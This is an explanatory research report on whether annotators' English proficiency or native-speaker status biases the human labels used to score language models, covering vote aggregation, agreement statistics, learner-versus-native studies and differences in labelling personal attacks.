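# Does the English proficiency or native-speaker background of human annotators bias the labels used to evaluate language models?

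## How do human labels become a model's score, and what is a native speaker?

Language models are computer programs that process and generate text. Researchers commonly test one by giving it texts that people have already labelled and scoring it on how often its output matches the labels. These people, called annotators, may be students, in-house staff or crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks on an online platform. Some annotators of English texts have spoken English since early childhood, while others learned it later and to very different levels. If those differences affect the labels, they can also affect the models' scores.

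### From ten opinions to one label

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) illustrates how human labels usually become a model's score. Crowdworkers who had passed a ten-question test judged whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten workers labelled each of the 115,737 comments.

Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack and three do not. Under majority voting, the comment gets the label "attack". This becomes the gold label, which researchers treat as correct when they score a model, and the three dissenting votes are dropped. A model that outputs "attack" is marked right, and a model that outputs "not an attack" is marked wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's output matches the gold label. If three of the seven had voted the other way, the gold label would have been "not an attack",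 and the second model would have been marked right instead of the first, even though neither model had changed.

Wulczyn and colleagues doubted that such a comment has a single true class, so they trained some classifiers on the proportions of votes (0.7 attack, 0.3 not) and others on the majority label. The classifiers trained on proportions were better even at predicting the majority label, so the minority votes carried information. The best of them scored 96.59 on a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks attacks above other comments, where 100 is perfect. The same design trained on majority labels scored 95.90.

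Other projects settle disagreements differently. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act with awareness of risk, used three annotators per item. They were unanimous on 165 items, split two to one on 67 and tied on 11, and reviewers decided the cases that remained open. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes labels for whether a source text supports a model's answer. In the first round, two annotators judged each sample, and more joined when they disagreed, up to six. The annotators labeled each sentence, and the whole answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so a single misread sentence can fail an otherwise sound answer.

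Besides providing gold labels, people rate systems' outputs and supply human baselines for comparison. For example, *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes four annotators who scored a question-answering character's replies from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent). To get a human baseline, Wulczyn and colleagues randomly split each comment's annotators into two groups, treated one group's pooled judgement as the truth, and measured how well the other group predicted it. By this measure, their classifier did as well as three crowdworkers combined.

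Finally, researchers use human labels to check automatic judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. The annotators for *AURA-Eval* worked without seeing the judge's labels, so those labels could not influence them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines whether the choice of annotator population changes the result of such a check.

### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

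In an objective task, such as deciding whether "run" is a noun or a verb in "a long run", researchers assume that each item has one right answer. Competent people may reasonably differ in a subjective task, such as judging whether a remark is offensive. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that if 40% of speakers find a statement offensive and 60% do not, the split is a fact about that community, and a gold label of "not hate speech" erases it.

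The line between the two kinds of task is blurred, and entailment is the usual hard case. An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. This looks like logic, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, lists entailment among mostly objective tasks.

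But when Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) gave 225 such items to five annotators each, all five agreed on only 105. In one item, the premise describes a dog playing with a football and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Three annotators chose neutral, and two chose entailment because they thought a dog at play is most likely happy.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for this. Annotators rated their confidence at 4.67 on average on a six-point scale for items that split three to two, compared with 5.39 for unanimous items. The sample somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Riedler and colleagues picked only items that an earlier dataset had labelled neutral. But adding annotators would probably not remove the splits. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement about entailment persisted with more ratings.

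### What agreement measures

Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage can be very misleading when one label is rare. Artstein describes a biology text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to passages that rename a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 words or symbols, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

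Researchers therefore usually correct for chance, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two annotators, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1, which could stand for "no attack" and "attack". They agree on 0 for five items and on 1 for one item. Only Owen chooses 1 for three items, and only Meg chooses 1 for the remaining item.

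Meg and Owen differ on four items of ten, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave 20 labels, 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two of those labels drawn at random would differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

When annotators have many labels to choose from, they rarely match by chance, so the correction is small. The annotators of *AURA-Eval*, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.771 and an alpha of 0.742. According to Artstein, computational linguists usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. The Wikipedia attack labels had an alpha of only 0.45, which Wulczyn and colleagues found to be in line with other crowdsourced work on toxic comments. On a task like that, a low alpha alone is not enough to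 tell careless work from honest differences of opinion.

A high alpha also does not show that labels are correct. Artstein calls reliable annotation necessary but not sufficient for correct annotation. For example, five German-speaking learners of English might all read "eventually" as "possibly", because that is what the German word *eventuell* means. Given the premise "After three reminders she eventually paid" and the hypothesis "She paid", all five would choose neutral, although the correct label is entailment. They would agree just as well as five people who knew the word and chose entailment.

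Alpha also treats annotators as interchangeable, so a single value for a mixed pool doesn't show whether one language group labels differently from another. And a good overall alpha can hide low agreement on part of the data. The four people who rated the question-answering character reached an alpha of 0.786 overall and 0.794 on its direct answers, but only 0.097 on its evasive replies, which were about half of the data. Similarly, a dataset of mostly plain sentences could have a respectable alpha even if its annotators were guessing at the idioms.

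### Native status, proficiency and use

Researchers usually describe annotators' English by recording whether they are native speakers. In annotation research, a native speaker is normally someone who reports English as a first language (L1), meaning one acquired from early childhood. A second language (L2) is one learned later. Native status therefore describes when a person acquired English. It is distinct from proficiency, which is how well they understand and use English, as measured by a test or their own rating, and from how often they use it.

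Many tests report proficiency on the CEFR, a six-step European scale from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery. The Council of Europe, which publishes the scale, describes the levels as broad bands on a continuum and states that C2 "has no relation whatsoever" to the performance of an idealised native speaker. Professional translators and interpreters work well above C2. A person's level can also differ between skills. Adults often read far better than they speak, which matters here because annotators of text mostly read.

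A Dutch professor who lectures and writes in English every day may be at C2 but is not a native speaker. She may do better on difficult text than many native speakers. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* (Vulchanova, Vulchanov and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Street and Dąbrowska in which young adult native speakers' understanding of English passive sentences and quantifiers (words such as "every") varied with their education. Many labelling tasks require annotators to understand such constructions.

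A Nigerian who grew up speaking English is a native speaker by upbringing, though perhaps of a variety whose norms differ from those of London or Chicago. Other people may not regard them as one. The textbook chapter *Linguistic data in morphosyntax* quotes Nuzhat Amin, a speaker of Pakistani English in Canada, who knew English better than any other language. But her colleagues, including linguists, often treated her as non-native, which she attributed to her accent and to not being white.

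A yes-or-no question about being a native speaker fits people raised with two languages worst. In *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021) profile "Amy", who moved from Hong Kong to Toronto at two. She spoke only Cantonese at first and began to hear English at preschool at three. At 23, she uses English for nearly everything except talking to her parents, but still calls Cantonese her mother tongue. A form that asks for one first language may well list hers as Cantonese and so count English, her strongest language, as her second.

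Native speakers can also come to sound less native after long use of another language. Vulchanova and colleagues report that Austrians who had lived for a long time in an English-speaking environment sounded less native in German to monolingual listeners from Austria. This finding concerns their speech and does not show that their reading had suffered.

Some datasets now record more than whether an annotator is a native speaker. In Riedler and colleagues' entailment study, the one with the happy dog, most of the 21 annotators were not native speakers of English. Riedler and colleagues report their first languages, the average age at which they began to acquire English (7.7 years) and their average self-rating for reading (5.7 out of 6). Self-ratings have limits, but these details describe the pool much better than "non-native" would. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether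 native speakers would have shown similar patterns.

Linguists have criticised the term "native speaker" for decades. Cheng and colleagues argue that it conflates a person's history, proficiency and identity, so researchers and participants may understand it differently. Even people trained in linguistics can disagree about its meaning. On the blog Languagehat, two former linguistics graduate students argued over whether it describes a person's biography or competence.

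*What does "Native speaker" mean, anyway?* (Grammon and Babel) traces the idea of the native speaker to 19th-century European nationalism and colonialism, and argues that people still use it to exclude others. *Rejecting nativeness to produce a more accurate and just Linguistics* (Birkeland, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating it as an objective category of analysis. *Finding our ROLE* (Namboodiripad, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that such labels lack empirical validity.

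The linguist Mark Liberman does not go that far. In a comment under Grammon and Babel's post, he grants that the concept causes trouble beyond simple cases, but maintains that people who have spoken a language from childhood usually know it in a way that most adult learners do not. In annotation data, a "native speaker" column is a fair record of what people reported about their childhood, and it may well be associated with better English on average, but it is a weak measure of how well any one annotator reads.

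### Three meanings of "bias"

The claim that non-native annotators bias a dataset may mean one of three things, each with different consequences for a gold label.

People who say that weaker English biases labels may mean that it adds random error. All annotators make some random errors, and Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four tasks. If people with weaker English make more errors, but in no particular direction, their labels are noisier. Majority voting removes some of that noise because independent errors tend to cancel out. Strictly speaking, annotator bias is a systematic shift in labels tied to who the annotators are, so random error doesn't count as bias.

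They may mean a systematic shift away from the right answer, as when the German speakers misread "eventually". Voting does not correct a misreading that the annotators share, and adding ten more annotators with the same first language would only make the wrong gold label look more reliable.

Or they may mean a legitimate difference of judgement. Two groups can understand every word of a comment and still differ over whether it is rude. The gold label then depends on how many members of each group were in the pool. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes majority voting on such tasks as a form of discrimination that silences minority views, and argues that the result typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective. That argument concerns race, gender and region more than first language, so whether language background divides annotators in the same way needs separate evidence. Even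 a clear difference between native and non-native ratings of offensiveness would not show that either group had made a mistake, because there is no independent right answer.

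## Do non-native annotators make more mistakes when there is a right answer?

Non-native annotators usually make somewhat more mistakes, although some of these may be errors in the gold labels. The most direct evidence comes from one experiment in *Rethinking Annotation* (Yoo, Putri and colleagues, 2022), which compared how often language learners and native speakers matched the gold labels on items from existing datasets.

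### Learners and native speakers on four tasks

Yoo and colleagues recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, and three native speakers of each language. None was an expert annotator, and most of the participants were students. They worked on four tasks:

- sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative
- entailment
- named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and so on
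- reading comprehension, which means marking the words in a passage that answer a question

Each task had 120 items per language, and annotators did them ten at a time over six days.

Half the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half could use only a machine translation of each text (into Korean, in the English example that Yoo and colleagues print). Learners without this help, working only from the English text, might do worse.

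Native speakers averaged 8.53 correct answers out of ten, and learners averaged 7.48. Learners with a dictionary did somewhat better (7.72) than learners with a translation (7.31). Learners were also slower, taking 6.68 minutes for ten items compared with 4.07 for native speakers. Agreement was 0.77 among native speakers, 0.70 among learners with dictionaries and 0.67 among learners with translations. These figures measure the overlap between pairs of annotators and, unlike alpha, do not correct for chance.

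| Average score out of 10 | Native speakers, all languages | Learners, all languages | Learners of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9.00 | 7.94 | 7.87 |
| Entailment | 7.59 | 6.60 | 6.81 |
| Named entities | 8.99 | 8.05 | 8.59 |
| Reading comprehension | 8.51 | 7.41 | 7.11 |

The gap is close to one point on every task, which is surprising because spotting a name seems to take much less English than working out what follows from a sentence. But the scores are not quite comparable across tasks. Sentiment and entailment scores are counts of right answers. Scores for names and reading comprehension are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of what the annotator marked was correct) with recall (how much of the correct material the annotator marked). An annotator who marks "York" instead of "New York" therefore gets partial credit.

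The groups were also small. With three native speakers per language, one careless person could shift the native average noticeably.

### What happens when they vote

Most gold labels come from several people, so a group's accuracy matters more than an individual's. When Yoo and colleagues took majority votes, the native speakers' labels were wrong on about 19 of 120 items and the learners' on 21.5. Voting reduced the accuracy gap between native speakers and learners from more than ten percentage points for individuals to about two.

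The learners had an advantage here, because their votes seem to have pooled six people against three native speakers. But learners voting in threes got only 22 or 23 wrong. For English alone, panels of three were about level:

| Wrong majority labels on English items | Native speakers | Learners with dictionary | Learners with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (of 120) | 12 | 23 | 14 |
| Entailment (of 120) | 35 | 39 | 29 |
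| Named entities (of 120) | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Reading comprehension (of 120) | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| Total (of 480) | 91 | 101 | 89 |

Each column is based on a handful of people, so the small differences between totals mean little. Still, these results do not show that native speakers produce clearly better English gold labels.

Yoo and colleagues also tested whether learners' labels would make worse training data. They had too few labels to train a model, so they simulated more by changing some of the labels on 10,000 items from the original datasets to match each group's pattern of errors. On English sentiment, a model trained on the original labels scored 89.56. Models trained on simulated labels scored 87.59 for native speakers, 86.64 for learners with dictionaries and 85.39 for learners with translations. A model trained on text machine-translated from other languages scored 79.25. Overall,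 they report that models trained on learners' labels reached 94.44% of the performance of models trained on the original ones.

A second version kept the spread of votes instead of the majority label. In that version, the native speakers' simulated labels scored much lower than the learners' on English sentiment (70.66 against 85.75). Yoo and colleagues attribute this to low agreement among their native annotators.

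The simulation probably understates the harm of real errors. It scattered wrong labels randomly across a whole class of items, but real annotators make more mistakes on difficult items, and a model can learn a consistent mistake more easily than random noise. The simulation also concerns errors in training data, whereas a wrong label in a test set lowers the score of every model that answers that item correctly.

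### The native speakers' vote should have been better

The natives' 19 wrong labels are the odd number in these results. If three people are each right 85.3% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.853³ + (3 × 0.853² × 0.147) ≈ 0.94

The native panels should therefore have got about 7 of 120 items wrong, but they were right only about 84% of the time, no better than a single native speaker.

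Some of this comes from the scoring. An individual who marked half of a name correctly earned partial credit, but a majority answer that differed from the gold label counted as wrong. The sentiment task avoids this problem because it has two labels and every vote produced a winner. Individual native speakers were right 90% of the time on sentiment, so if their errors were independent, the majority vote would have been wrong on three or four of the 120 items. It was wrong on ten, on average across the three languages.

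So either the native speakers tended to stumble on the same items, or some of the gold labels are wrong.

Learners' answers to the English entailment items cluster in a similar way. Individual learners matched the gold label only 68% of the time, yet their agreement with each other was 0.84. Two people with that accuracy and independent errors would agree at most 57% of the time, so the learners were mostly giving the same "wrong" answers.

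One of those items has the premise "People standing at street corner in France" and the hypothesis "Some people are taking a tour of the factory". The gold label is contradiction, which makes sense if both sentences describe the same people. If they may describe different people, neutral is the better answer. Both the learners and the native speakers chose neutral, so limited English does not explain their disagreement with the gold label.

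Yoo and colleagues list unreliable gold labels among the main reasons learners failed on both sentiment and entailment. The Korean sentiment labels, for example, come from reviewers' star ratings of films. A reviewer may write something lukewarm and still award nine stars, and even an annotator fluent in Korean cannot infer that rating from the text.

Riedler and colleagues' entailment study, the one with the happy dog, supports the same suspicion. Its items came from SNLI, as did Yoo and colleagues' English entailment items. The annotators' majority vote changed 31 of the 225 items from neutral to entailment. Doubtful labels are a simpler explanation for much of this disagreement than the annotators' English, though only a careful review of the items could settle how much. Most of the annotators were not native speakers, but they could look up any word they did not know, and Yoo and colleagues'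 native speakers also contradicted SNLI, on 35 of 120 items.

### When native speakers define the right answer

Another problem with counting mistakes this way is that a learner's "accuracy" partly measures agreement with an earlier group of native speakers. According to Yoo and colleagues, those speakers chose the original gold labels by majority vote.

This would be harmless if the earlier group had simply understood the texts, but it would favour native speakers unfairly if that group also shared habits unrelated to comprehension, such as how readily they treat a likely conclusion as certain. Yoo and colleagues' results do not show which was the case. Their own native speakers often disagreed with the gold labels, however, so the advantage cannot have been overwhelming.

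Native speakers are, by definition, the standard for grammatical acceptability. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced a dataset for testing whether models can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, follows a tradition dating to Noam Chomsky's work in 1957, in which a correct grammar of a language produces all and only the sentences that its native speakers accept. The dataset's labels come from linguists' publications, where the linguists judged the example sentences themselves or checked them with native speakers.

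Some evaluations of language models use a similar standard. The evaluator instructions in *METAL* (2024) define acceptability as "does this sound right to a native speaker?", as opposed to following the rules of grammar. *MENLO* (2025) evaluates the "native-like quality" of models' responses in 47 languages. Its annotators had to pass a fluency certification, and the company that supplied them recruited, when possible, in places where the language is in general use.

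If a fluent Dutch speaker and a native speaker disagree on such a task, the Dutch speaker is wrong by definition. That is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether text sounds native. But it means the gap between the groups is partly built into the task, so the gap is not independent evidence that non-native annotators are careless or confused.

Native speakers also differ among themselves, so one native speaker's judgment is a poor substitute for the group's. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, tried to predict native speakers' ratings of sentences taken from essays by non-native writers. The average non-expert native speaker predicted those ratings with a correlation of only 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. A simple statistical model based on four-word sequences and a count of misspellings reached 0.528.

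### Missing articles and misunderstood sentences

The best comparison of grammatical judgement with comprehension comes from psycholinguistics. Dąbrowska, Becker and Miorelli (2020), in *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?*, tested 45 native speakers of English, 45 people who had moved to an English-speaking country as adults, and 45 who had learned English in a classroom. They matched the groups for age and education.

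In one task, participants read a sentence and had ten seconds to decide whether it was grammatical. Many of the errors barely affect the meaning, as in "Tom is reading book in the bathtub". Native speakers were right 95% of the time, the immigrants 90% and the classroom learners 87%. The other task tested grammar that changes the meaning, by asking participants which of two pictures matched a sentence. For example, some baskets can be empty if "Every dog is in a basket", but not if "Every basket has a dog in it". Native speakers scored 97%, the immigrants 95% and the classroom learners 97%, and the statistical analysis showed no real difference between the groups.

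So these learners understood English sentences about as well as native speakers did, but missed more of the small errors. The groups still overlapped heavily on grammaticality. Dąbrowska and colleagues defined a normal range from a larger sample of 340 native speakers, and on the written task 82% of the immigrants and 64% of the classroom learners fell within it.

The participants were unusually well educated, and most had taken an online linguistics course. Dąbrowska and colleagues estimate that most of the non-native speakers had B2 to C1 English, so the results may not hold for weaker readers.

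The learners were also more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence than to reject a grammatical one. The three groups scored 98%, 96% and 93% on grammatical sentences, and 91%, 84% and 81% on ungrammatical ones.

*Determiner-Number Specification and Non-Local Agreement Computation in L1 and L2 Processing* reports a similar pattern. First-language speakers judged 89% of the sentences correctly and second-language speakers 84%, and the groups differed significantly only on the ungrammatical sentences. *Adult Chinese Spanish L2ers' acquisition of phi-agreement and temporal concord* also found Chinese learners of Spanish less accurate than native speakers. By contrast, *Going Native?* found no difference in accuracy on agreement errors, and its title links native-like performance to similarity between a learner's two languages.

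If non-native annotators overlook missing articles and wrong verb endings, they will rate faulty text too highly. This is a systematic bias, so voting will not remove it. It would raise the scores of models that make many such errors relative to models that make none. Since current models rarely drop articles in English, the effect on their fluency scores is probably small. It could be larger when annotators judge the output of a weak model or the writing of language learners.

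When the text contains few errors, the gap may disappear. Alzahrani (2025), in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*, asked first- and second-language speakers of English to rate sentences written by ChatGPT or by people on a five-point scale. Overall, participants rated ChatGPT's sentences higher, and the language groups did not differ significantly. Alzahrani did not examine the second-language speakers' proficiency, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the groups were the same. But the result fits the pattern, since sentences written for this kind of experiment contain few errors to miss.

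### Translation and fluency ratings

People who rate translations are usually asked about adequacy (does it keep the meaning?) and fluency (does it read naturally?). Few studies directly compare native and non-native raters, though one might expect native speakers to judge fluency better. Researchers have paid more attention to raters' professional training.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites work by Castilho and colleagues in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores for both fluency and adequacy than professional translators did. This held for every language pair tested, covering 11 languages. Castilho and colleagues suggested that people without translation training miss subtle differences between a good translation and a slightly wrong one.

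Two checks on claims that machine translation had matched human translators also compared translators with non-translators. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) compared professional translators with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) required its non-translators to be native speakers of the target language with at least C1 proficiency in the source language. This requirement keeps the effects of weak language skills from being mistaken for the effects of a lack of training. A study that compared native-speaking professionals with non-native crowdworkers could not separate the two effects.

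Being a native speaker may be little guarantee of reliable ratings. In a small evaluation for *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 translations from English into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguistic expert and a native-speaking researcher agreed well, with a kappa of 0.67 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). An untrained native speaker had a kappa of only 0.13 with the expert on adequacy and almost exactly zero with the researcher.

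The untrained speaker's average scores were close to the researcher's (3.64 compared with 3.84 for adequacy), but the two disagreed about which translations deserved high scores. This is only one person, who may have understood the five-point scale differently, and the language is not English. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat being a native speaker as a qualification for rating text.

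### The same answer, more slowly

Non-native readers often take longer to reach an answer. *CELER* (Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) tracked the eye movements of 69 native and 296 non-native speakers as they read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, each followed by a simple question. Non-native speakers spent 693 milliseconds on each word they looked at, compared with 362 for native speakers, and skipped fewer words.

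The gap was smaller in an earlier dataset that Berzak and colleagues reanalysed. Dutch university students reading an Agatha Christie novel in English spent about 13% longer on each word than native speakers.

A slow reader may still understand everything. But many crowdworkers earn a fixed sum per item, so someone who needs nearly twice as long to read each one has to accept a lower hourly wage or hurry. The learners in Yoo and colleagues' study had as long as they needed, so their accuracy may not reliably predict how accurate people at the same level would be on a platform that rewards speed.

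*Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (Frenkel, Falah and colleagues, 2026) uses better data on comprehension, in which 1,106 non-native speakers from 18 language backgrounds and 95 native speakers read the same 12 English texts and answered two questions on each. Comparing their answers would measure the comprehension gap far more reliably than three native speakers per language can, and researchers could break the gap down by first language.

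### How much English does a task need?

For some tasks, annotators do not need to know the language. Tsygankova, Marini and colleagues (2020), in *Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotations*, asked people to mark names in Indonesian, Russian or Hindi text. Some were fluent, and others had never studied the language. The non-speakers got an hour of training, a practice exercise in English and two and a half hours with the foreign text. They could look up names online but could not use machine translation.

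| F1 against gold labels | Fluent speakers | Non-speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 78.0 | 57.7 |
| Russian | 68.1 | 50.9 |
| Hindi | 82.9 | 42.8 |

The non-speakers relied on clues they could spot without understanding the text. In Indonesian and Russian, over 90% of the words they marked began with a capital letter. Hindi has no capitals, so they worked from a version in Latin letters and looked for familiar sounds, such as "paakistaan" and "biibiisii hindii" (BBC Hindi). As a result, they mostly found the names of countries and famous Western names, and missed about two thirds of the names in the Hindi text.

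The non-speakers also improved with practice. In Hindi, their average score rose from 24.5 after half an hour to 41.8 after two and a half hours. For Indonesian, models trained on their labels performed about as well as models trained on fluent speakers' labels, although the non-speakers had labelled twice as much text.

*Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data* (2019) describes a similar exercise in Bengali. Two people who did not speak the language spent about five hours marking easy names such as "Gaza" and "ABC". A model trained on their labels, using a method that allowed for the many names they had missed, beat earlier models by more than five points.

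The fluent speakers' F1 of 68.1 in Russian is low for people reading their own language. Models trained on fluent speakers' labels also scored 15 to 20 points below models trained on the gold labels, and Tsygankova and colleagues suspect that the speakers had too little training in the task. Much of the difficulty lies in conventions, such as where a name begins and ends, which Yoo and colleagues' learners complained about. Entailment and name tagging both have rules that a person can get wrong in any language, which may help explain why native speakers had no larger advantage on entailment than on names.

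Tsygankova and colleagues thought non-speakers were unlikely to produce usable entailment labels, because the task requires understanding both sentences. Missing a single "not" or "every" can reverse the answer. Sentiment should usually be easier to label, since an annotator who knows "terrible" can often do without the rest of the review, although not when it uses irony or slang. Some comprehension questions, such as those about a date, require little more than searching for numbers, but even a good reader may get one wrong if it depends on an idiom. Judging grammar or fluency should require the most detailed knowledge of the language, because the annotator has to notice errors that don't change the meaning.

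Yoo and colleagues found one clear failure of this last, idiomatic kind in Indonesian. A question used a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by", which a native speaker understands as "religion". All the native speakers found the answer in the passage, but every learner missed it. Items that every learner got wrong were rare, with at most three among the 120 items in any task.

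## Do native and non-native annotators judge attacks, tone and emotion differently?

Native and non-native annotators differ on the two judgements that researchers have compared most directly. Native English speakers labelled more Wikipedia comments as personal attacks than non-native speakers did, and non-native speakers more often saw sarcasm in tweets that were not meant sarcastically. There is less evidence on emotion, and hardly any on politeness and humour.

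### Six labels from each group

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) ran the main early test in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*. They used the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had collected, because the public release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, includes demographic data for 2,190 of the 4,053 crowdworkers who annotated them, including whether English was their first language.

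Al Kuwatly and colleagues kept only comments that at least six native and six non-native speakers had labelled. This left 2,547 comments, 2,038 for training and 509 for testing. For each comment, they combined six randomly chosen labels from native speakers into one, then did the same with six from non-native speakers. This produced two copies of the dataset, with the same comments but labels from different groups. A third, mixed copy used three labels from each group.

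They then trained 20 classifiers on each copy by adapting DistilBERT, a small language model, and drew a fresh set of labels for each one. They scored the classifiers against all three sets of test labels. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Labels used for training | F1 on native labels | F1 on non-native labels | F1 on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Non-native | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
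| Mixed | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.772 |

Labels from native speakers made better training data in every comparison. Al Kuwatly and colleagues infer that native speakers seem to be "generally better at identifying personal attacks", and that non-native speakers could not recognize some attacks that native speakers found.

The comments may not be typical. Wulczyn and colleagues aimed for ten labels per comment, but a comment needed at least twelve to have six from each group, and only about 2% of the dataset qualified. This is probably a minor problem, since Al Kuwatly and colleagues got very similar results when they no longer required both groups to label the same comments.

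### Why 20 classifiers are not 20 observations

Al Kuwatly and colleagues compared the 20 scores that classifiers trained on native speakers' labels got on the mixed labels with the 20 scores of those trained on non-native speakers' labels. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates how often two sets of numbers would differ this much if they came from the same distribution. The result was p = 0.001, and they concluded that the two groups of annotators differ.

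That p-value isn't meaningful because all 20 classifiers learned from the same 2,038 comments, with labels drawn from the same pool of people, rather than from a new group of annotators each time. If exactly six native speakers had labelled a comment, all 20 native-trained classifiers got identical labels for it. Where there were more labels to choose from, the draws still overlapped heavily.

The test therefore shows that the gap would probably reappear if someone reran the procedure on the same data, but not that it would reappear with other native and non-native speakers. Al Kuwatly and colleagues stopped at 20 classifiers for practical reasons. If they had trained 200 per group and seen the same spread of scores, the p-value would have been far smaller, even with no additional annotators.

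A better test would treat annotators as the unit of analysis, for example by repeatedly shuffling the "native" and "non-native" tags among them and checking how often a gap this large appears by chance. Without such a test, the F1 table suggests a difference, but its p-value provides little evidence about native speakers in general.

### Cleaner labels or a lower threshold?

If the gap is real, it may be because native speakers made fewer mistakes. Classifiers learn more from clean labels than from noisy ones, so native labels could be better training data even for predicting non-native speakers' judgments. This would explain why classifiers trained on native labels scored 0.818 on the non-native labels, while those trained on non-native labels scored only 0.786.

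Two of the three kinds of classifier scored slightly better against the non-native labels than against the native ones. If the non-native labels had contained more random error, they should generally have been harder to predict. The non-native speakers also agreed with each other slightly more, with an alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.46 for native speakers. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the non-native speakers did not label more carelessly.

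The rival explanation is that native speakers had a lower threshold and labelled some comments as attacks that non-native speakers considered merely rude. Their labels would then give a classifier more examples of attacks, which would probably explain its higher score on non-native labels. Attacks are fairly rare in these data, and a classifier that has seen few examples of something is often too cautious about flagging it.

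In an invented example, non-native speakers label 80 of 500 test comments as attacks. A cautious classifier flags 56 comments, 54 of them among the 80, for an F1 of 0.79. A bolder classifier flags 70, 64 of them among the 80, for an F1 of 0.85. The bolder classifier scores higher on these labels just by flagging more comments. It catches ten more attacks and raises only four more false alarms among the 420 comments not labeled as attacks.

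Al Kuwatly and colleagues found a similar pattern. On every set of test labels, their classifiers trained on native speakers' labels had higher sensitivity (the share of attacks caught) than those trained on non-native speakers' labels. Specificity (the share of harmless comments left unflagged) differed very little.

### Native speakers flag more comments

The simplest way to look for a difference in thresholds is to count how often each group chose "attack". Al Kuwatly and colleagues do not give these rates. Robert Munro worked at CrowdFlower, the crowdsourcing company whose platform Wulczyn and colleagues used. He had already pointed out that anyone could compare the groups' answers in the published data (Munro, 2017).

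*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2022) compared native and non-native annotators' labels for personal attacks, along with two related sets of labels from the same Wikipedia project. The comparison counted only comments that both groups had labelled.

| Share of labels that were positive | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 19.95% | 14.40% |
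| Aggression | 23.20% | 16.08% |
| Toxicity | 16.93% | 11.80% |

Native speakers flagged about 40% more comments on each task. This gap was larger than the gaps by gender, age or education. The attack and aggression labels cover the same comments, so the three rows are not all independent evidence.

The comparison may also be flawed because Liu and colleagues do not mention equalising the number of labels from each group, so some comments may count for more in one group's rate than in the other's. Wulczyn and colleagues had picked about a third of the comments in the attack dataset at random, and a majority of annotators labelled only 0.9% of these as attacks. The rest came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and a majority labelled 16.9% of those as attacks. If a larger share of native speakers' labels were on blocked users' comments, their attack rate would be higher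 even if both groups judged every comment alike.

The gap nonetheless fits the idea of a lower threshold, and so do the results for education. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that labels from people who had gone no further than high school also made better training data than labels from people with more education (0.873 against 0.839 on mixed labels). Their reasoning about language would imply that less educated people are better at identifying attacks, but they do not draw that conclusion. The more natural explanation is that less educated annotators flagged more comments as attacks. Liu and colleagues found that people without a bachelor's degree called 17.63% of comments attacks, compared with 15.81% for people with one.

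The same pattern holds for age. Annotators over 30 flagged more comments than younger ones, and classifiers trained on their labels scored higher. Gender is the exception, since women flagged more comments than men but classifiers trained on the two groups' labels scored about the same.

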